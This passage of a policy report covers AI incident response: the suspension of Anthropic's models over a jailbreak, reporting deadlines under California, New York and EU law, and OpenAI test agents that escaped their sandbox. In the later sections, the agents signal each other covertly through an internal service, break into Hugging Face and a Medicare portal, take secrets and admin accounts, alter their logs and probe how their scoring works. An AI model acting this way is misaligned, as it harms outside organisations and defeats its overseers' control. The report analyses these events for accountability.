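The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that export controls could keep some researchers away from the model they needed to repair. The department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 on 26 June, two weeks into the suspension. Nobody has said how much the restriction slowed the work.

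### Was the jailbreak the only reason?

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had argued with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the directive. The White House told Axios that the administration had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the directive, after learning that an organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without any such threat.

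A later Washington Post report, summarised by Herrera and Nolan, suggests that the government was preparing the order before anyone found the jailbreak. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also covered the Post report.

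If the Post is right, Amazon's warning triggered the directive but was only part of the cause. This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use and which a jailbreak of Fable 5 did not make more dangerous. It would also mean Anthropic could not end the suspension just by blocking Amazon's technique, because a better classifier would not change who receives Mythos.

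### From deadlock to partial return

Lutnick spoke several times that weekend with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's security researchers met officials at the Commerce Department. WIRED reported that the officials included representatives of CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. Sources disagree on whether Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part.

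The meetings ended with the controls still in place. Anthropic repeated that the concerns were overblown, while officials still believed that users could access some of Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable 5. A person briefed on the talks told WIRED that the department was willing to let Fable 5 return, but probably only once Anthropic had fully resolved the jailbreak concerns.

By 18 June, the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and create a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are, according to a Politico report cited by Herrera and Nolan. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

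Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again before the controls ended. They included organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 users had to wait for the general return on 1 July. Some of Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners may have waited longer for Mythos 5, because the company was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

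The model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models, because the government could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public.

### The researchers' open letter

On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross asking them to lift the directive. The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later passed 100, according to SC Media. The signatories included security staff and executives from Nvidia, Adobe and Sophos.

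The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that they were "not uniquely good" at it. In their view, the jailbreak only let people check code for security problems, which defenders do every day with other models. The directive had taken the best tools away from those defenders. Some signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but they agreed that any controls should come from a transparent process based on scientific evaluation, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

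Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to one signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions any defender would ask. Her opinion carries more weight than the number of signatures, because many of the other signatories may not have seen the report. The letter also couldn't address whatever the NSA had found, or the government's worries about who was getting Mythos. The controls stayed in place for another 16 days, and there is no sign that the letter got them lifted sooner.

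### The new classifier

Anthropic never accepted that the jailbreak was serious, but it trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's assessment, but if its account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension.

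The 99% figure applies only to that one technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. Even if the technique worked only once in every 200 independent attempts, someone who tried it 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, which makes repeated attempts riskier for attackers.

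The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for how many more. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. If a software company sent 10,000 such requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 2% of them, Opus 4.8 would answer 200 more requests a day, even though the company had chosen Fable 5 because it was better.

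Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests. A user whose request is sent to Opus 4.8 may therefore get a similar answer, unless its own safeguards block the request. This supports Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak gave attackers little. It also suggests that the repair did more to satisfy the government than to limit what attackers could do.

Anthropic hasn't said when it finished the classifier, but most of the work was probably complete by 27 June. That day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, while other agencies had already decided it could safely return. If most of the work was complete by then, the repair took at most 15 days and approvals took the last three days.

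### What Anthropic promised

Besides the classifier, the settlement included three undertakings by Anthropic. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes them from Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which withdrew the controls. Anthropic would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases (including for future models), and tell the government about any malicious activity.

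None of the reported commitments has a deadline, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic was late in meeting them, as with OpenAI's promises to Canada. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the letter *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic published further commitments of its own. It promised government testers earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which has four criteria:

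- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, when one side was talking about a national security threat and the other about routine security work. But the two sides could still have scored Amazon's technique differently. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same things. The fact that other models could do the same things would lower the score on the first criterion, but the jailbreak's simplicity could raise it on the last two.

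Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary defences in place "immediately" for the most severe jailbreaks, but only after confirming their severity. The promise sets no time limit for that confirmation, and severity was what the two sides disagreed about in June.

### No stated deadline or test

The only reported deadline was for containment, with 90 minutes allowed for taking the models down. No official publicly set a date for the repair or for the government's decision on whether the repair was good enough. Officials and their associates described what might end the suspension, but their descriptions didn't match.

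| Source | What would end the suspension | Could Anthropic do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 13 June | A fix for the jailbreak | Yes, nearly: the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts |
| A person briefed on the talks, 15 June | Fully resolving the jailbreak concerns | Depends on which concerns |
| A source familiar with the administration's thinking, 15 June | A change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy" | Impossible to measure |
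| Press accounts of the government's demands, by 18 June | Guardrails that nobody can bypass | Probably not with current methods |

Sacks came closest to publicly stating what would end the suspension. He wrote on X that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that it was up to Anthropic to act, according to Tom's Hardware. But his post does not bind the Commerce Department, and he didn't say how often the patch had to block the jailbreak. The demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely, since security experts know of no way to make a model immune to every jailbreak.

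This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's position in the talks. The company had filed to go public, and its competitors' models were still on sale. It could not show that it had met the government's conditions, so it had good reason to offer more than a patch. The final terms go well beyond Amazon's technique, covering future models and the reporting of malicious activity. If there had been a published test, Anthropic could have passed it, asked for the suspension to be lifted, and discussed everything else later.

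The government had reasons to avoid a fixed test at first. On 12 June, officials had known about the jailbreak for only a day and could easily have set the wrong threshold. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical facts afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of the first few days, but it is much less convincing for the second week, when officials had been meeting Anthropic's engineers almost daily and could have written down what they still wanted.

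Customers had even less information than Anthropic. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that they got no warning and no transition period. Nolan reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. A business that had built a product on the model had to either wait or rebuild the product around another model, without knowing how long the suspension would last. On 18 June, an Anthropic executive said he was very confident that the models would return "in the coming days", and Fable 5 returned 13 days later.

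Members of Congress also had limited information. In an 18 June letter to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the directive's legal form.

The missing test did not make the case unusually slow. The controls lasted 18 days, compared with 29 days from order to return for ChatGPT in Italy, where the regulator had published a list of conditions. But Anthropic had more reason to hurry than OpenAI, because its best models were unavailable worldwide and ChatGPT was unavailable only in Italy. Anthropic also had only one technique to block. The government had reasons to hurry too. A long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, and French politicians were already citing the episode to argue against relying on it.

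The settlement didn't rule out another suspension. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the government's voluntary testing scheme. A developer in the same position would still not know in advance what it had to fix or by when.

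### Dated intervals

The intervals start with the government's call to Anthropic on 12 June. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but exactly when it did so is unclear.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 9 June 2026, at launch | 9 June 2026, at launch |
| Discovery | Between 9 and 11 June, by Amazon | Unclear; the directive described no specific fault |
| Notification | 12 June | 12 June |
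| Notification to acknowledgement | Same day | Same day |
| Notification to containment | Same day, about 9 hours after the 1 p.m. call | Same day |
| Notification to remediation | At most 18 days (30 June); probably at most 15 | No separate repair known |
| Notification to closure | 18 days (30 June); access returned after 19 days (1 July) | 14 days (26 June) for listed US organisations; 18 days (30 June) for the rest |
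| Notification to public disclosure | Same day | Same day |

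## Reporting deadlines in AI law: California, New York and the EU

When Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, no federal AI law set a deadline for Amazon or Anthropic to report it to the US government. California's AI safety law didn't require a report either, because the jailbreak hadn't injured anyone or caused a catastrophe.

California, New York and the EU have all passed laws on reporting AI incidents. The reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days and mostly apply to events much worse than a jailbreak. None of the laws sets a fixed deadline for developers to repair a general-purpose model such as Fable 5. The nearest thing to a repair deadline is an EU rule for faulty AI systems, which allows at most 15 working days.

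| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Large developers of such models | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most powerful models that have signed the code |
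| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | Usually a national regulator | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 15, 10 or 2 days | 15, 10, 5 or 2 days |
| What starts the clock | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred, or possibly a reasonable belief | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement |
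| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Set by each member state | None under the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act |
| Are reports public? | No, but there will be a yearly summary | Probably not | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

### California's 15 days

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

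- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

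The first three kinds require harm that has already happened, so only the fourth can give the state an early warning.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A user describing a planned shooting to a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident, so the deadline would probably not cover an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's.

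The Act doesn't define "discovering". Suppose monitoring software flags odd behaviour on 1 March, an engineer confirms on 10 March that the model was hiding its actions, and the company's lawyers decide on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. The report could be due on 16 March, 25 March or 4 April, depending on which event counts as discovery.

The state might also struggle to tell whether a report was late. The reporting form must have a field for the date of the incident, but the Act doesn't require one for the date the developer discovered it, so officials would have to find that out separately.

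If a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) fails to report as required, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. Smaller companies that train such models must also report, but the Act sets no civil penalty for them.

California's legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law because they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response. This makes sense for a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how long a developer took to report or fix a problem. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year, but the Act doesn't require it to include reporting or repair times.

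### New York's 72 hours

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and brought the Act closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because the two periods can start at different times. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the final amendment, said the 72 hours would start when the developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred. Under the bill that legislators passed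 in June 2025, the period also started when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

In the March example, a determination on 20 March would make the New York report due on 23 March. The California report would be due on 25 March if the deadline were counted from the engineer's confirmation on 10 March. If New York's deadline were instead counted from when the company had a reasonable belief, and the engineer's confirmation gave it that belief, the New York report would be due on 13 March. A company has less room to delay under that rule, because waiting for its lawyers to reach a conclusion doesn't postpone the deadline.

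Only New York's attorney general can enforce the Act. IRMI, an insurance and risk-management publisher, notes that people harmed by an incident can't sue under it. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's rules for systems and models

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they may be built on. For example, if a company builds and sells software that uses a large language model to rank job applicants, the company reports under Article 73 and the model's developer reports under Article 55. Article 73 applies because the software is a "high-risk" system, a category for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover incidents involving the most powerful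 general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

A "serious incident" under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This covers much more than California's definition. Recruitment software that illegally discriminates against women could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

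Providers have to report an incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or reasonably could have. They normally have at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. In some cases the period starts when the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a provider could lose several days if that organisation is slow to tell it.

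Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later. California also allows developers to amend a report.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The EU then adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that left the article's time limits unchanged. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Therefore, few if any providers are likely to have had to report under Article 73 yet.

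The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it only published a draft for consultation that September. The draft would narrow the reporting duty for sectors that already have equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, companies in those sectors would use Article 73 to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and would report everything else under their existing rules.

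### The timetable for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, so a voluntary code of practice suggests a timetable.

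Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set the following limits for the first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
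| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, even if it isn't sure the model was to blame. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the duty covers disruptions a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing.

After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A regulator that received all of them could get most of the dates needed to compare response times.

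The code is voluntary, so missing one of these limits is not in itself an offence. Developers can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in other ways that they comply with the Act. But a signatory that reported a death after two months would find it hard to argue that it had avoided undue delay. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

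### Do any of these rules set a repair deadline?

A developer could follow the EU code's timetable without repairing anything. A developer that took a year to resolve an incident would send an update every four weeks, about 13 in all. The 60-day limit for the final report starts only once the incident is resolved, so it does not limit how long the developer can take to resolve it.

California's emergency office reviews the reports it receives from developers and can pass them to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a repair or restrict a model. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. If a developer's framework promised to fix such incidents within 30 days, the state could enforce that promise. However, SB 53 doesn't require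 developers to make such a promise, and they have little reason to do so.

Article 73 requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate it "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action, but it sets no limit in days for these steps. It also forbids the provider to alter the system during the investigation in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it first tells the authorities. A provider that wants to test changes to a faulty system therefore has a reason to report early.

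The regulator must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. These can include ordering a provider to withdraw a dangerous system. If a provider used its full 15 days to report, the regulator would have to act by day 22.

The EU AI Act's closest thing to a repair deadline is in Article 79, which covers AI systems that pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a regulator investigates such a system and finds that it breaks the Act, the regulator must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The regulator sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, but the Act doesn't limit how long the investigation may take. A company could also meet the deadline by withdrawing the system, which contains the problem without fixing it.

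The Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this. If the EU had suspended Fable 5 under these powers, Anthropic would still have had to find out from officials how quickly it had to act and what would count as a fix.

### An agent breaks into a company's network

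Suppose that in January 2027 a developer tests its latest model as an agent. The model is already on sale in Europe and is large enough to fall under all the rules for general-purpose models. During the test, the agent finds a leaked password and logs into the network of an accounting firm with offices in New York and Paris. It reads some files and logs out. The developer discovers the break-in on 11 January. It injures nobody, and the firm spends €20,000 checking its computers.

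| Law | Does the developer have to report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | There was no death or injury, and the loss was far below $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Its definition of an incident is close to California's |
| Article 73 | No | The agent isn't part of a high-risk system |
| EU code of practice | Probably, by 16 January | The model carried out a cyberattack, if the breach counts as "serious" |

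Under the EU code, the developer would send its first update by 13 February if it had not yet resolved the incident. If it resolved it on 1 March, its final report would be due by 30 April. A developer could try to avoid these reports by arguing that reading a few files is not a serious breach. It would be less clear whether the developer had to report an incident involving a model it had never released in Europe.

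If the files contained personal data, the accounting firm might also have to report within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. Its report would be about the clients' data, and the firm might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

Suppose the agent also deleted entries from the developer's logs to hide what it had done. This could be California's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The exception for tests might not apply, because a test of hacking ability isn't necessarily designed to bring out deception. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would judge this first, and if it decided the risk was no higher, the state might never hear about the incident.

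In August 2026, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that summer "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave the exclusion for safety tests as one reason OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

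The emergency office defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This is reasonable up to a point, since officials could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. But an agent breaking into another company's network without being instructed to isn't trivial, and it would probably count as a "control incident" under the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

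A narrow definition also undermines one of SB 53's aims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before policymakers commit to stricter rules. It concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If developers report only after deaths or catastrophes, legislators will get most of that evidence too late.

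### Reports and enforcement so far

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 does not seem to be public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains how developers and members of the public can file a report confidentially, but gives no total. The office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review one from the public. If the accounting firm worked out what had happened and reported it to the state, the office would not have to review the report.

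Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." A lack of reports wouldn't prove that companies were breaking the law, because they may have had no incidents that met its definition.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No penalty for a late report under SB 53 appears to have been made public.

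The attack also led to calls for a stricter law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 had no repair deadline, but it would have required developers to have a "kill switch" for their models, which would have made containment faster.

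On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). He had just signed a law under which California will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks and recommend how to address them, according to *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). On 18 November, his office set out its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

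Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or recall under these powers, or to have said how many serious incidents developers have reported.

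The US government has turned to consumer protection law, which is much older than the AI laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

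The FTC is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. That power doesn't depend on how an AI law defines an incident, so the FTC could examine a break-in that California's law doesn't cover, for example if a company had misled customers about its safeguards. But developers have no deadline under this power for reporting an incident. The FTC can set a date for handing over documents only once it knows enough to ask for them.

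## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in Australia's Medicare portal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found that in June another agent had got into an Australian government website containing statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

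OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and the agency in charge of the Medicare portal then reportedly took another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details.

### Four warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to control what they can reach on the internet. Agents there could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.

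OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble four times, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Unclear |
| 27 June | Someone or something was scanning the internal network, and staff traced it to a hacking test | Let the test continue |
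| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to Artifactory were behaving unusually | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But the staff who investigated the alert had already seen that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand how important that was.

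OpenAI's repair in early July was quick, but it lasted less than 47 hours. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents had regained internet access by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew about, but it was testing agents on their ability to find new ones.

### How OpenAI found out that its agents were the attackers

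The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They used flaws in the company's software and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

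On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's platform. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but it had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. This was how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

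OpenAI's same-day notice is less impressive because OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had stopped it. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the agents to OpenAI before long.

It is unclear when OpenAI told any government about the attack. Its account of the first days of the response describes contacts with Hugging Face, outside advisers and the maker of Artifactory, but none with government officials. California's emergency office later said the attack fell below the threshold for a report under state law.

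### Stopping the agents

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own storage and created an administrator account for themselves.

OpenAI has since adopted a time limit. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

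Under the new rule, staff are also supposed to stop a test unless they know it is harmless. In June they let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The change will interrupt some harmless research, and a team under pressure to finish a model may be tempted to dismiss alerts too quickly. OpenAI set the limit for itself, so outsiders have no obvious way to check whether staff keep to it.

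OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

The models remained in use for a time after the tests stopped. An unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack, and by 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of models. It then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

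### The August reports and California's lawsuit

On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had asked the two organisations to assess the agents' behaviour.

METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* that some models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done.

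OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents broke in to get the solutions to their test, but METR later concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. A developer can stop agents from stealing solutions by storing them more securely, but that won't help much if the agents are trying to work out what the scoring system rewards.

California's lawsuit, which calls the attack foreseeable, followed on 16 November, 119 days after OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents.

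OpenAI's report contains evidence for both sides. In it, OpenAI describes the alert of 27 June and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But OpenAI also says that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, after it had fixed the earlier ones. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen that particular escape or only that its agents would keep trying to escape.

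### 83 days from the breach to the email

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed records of earlier training and testing and found the Medicare breach. An unreleased OpenAI model had been asked to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

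The dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct the events in Australian time.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (12 August) | 54 |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia (10 September) | 29 |
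| Total | 83 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have known about it earlier. The first period would then be shorter than 54 days and the second longer than 29 days.

Some accounts put the total at 84 days because they count from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In Australia, the agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, and the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California. Counting both events in the same time zone gives 83 days.

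During the first period, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach. Without the Hugging Face attack, the company might never have reviewed its "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". During the second period, OpenAI knew about the breach and chose to wait.

A reporting deadline would have affected only the second period. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of making its internal record, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the breach. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, but the breach did too little harm to count under that state's law.

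### Why OpenAI waited

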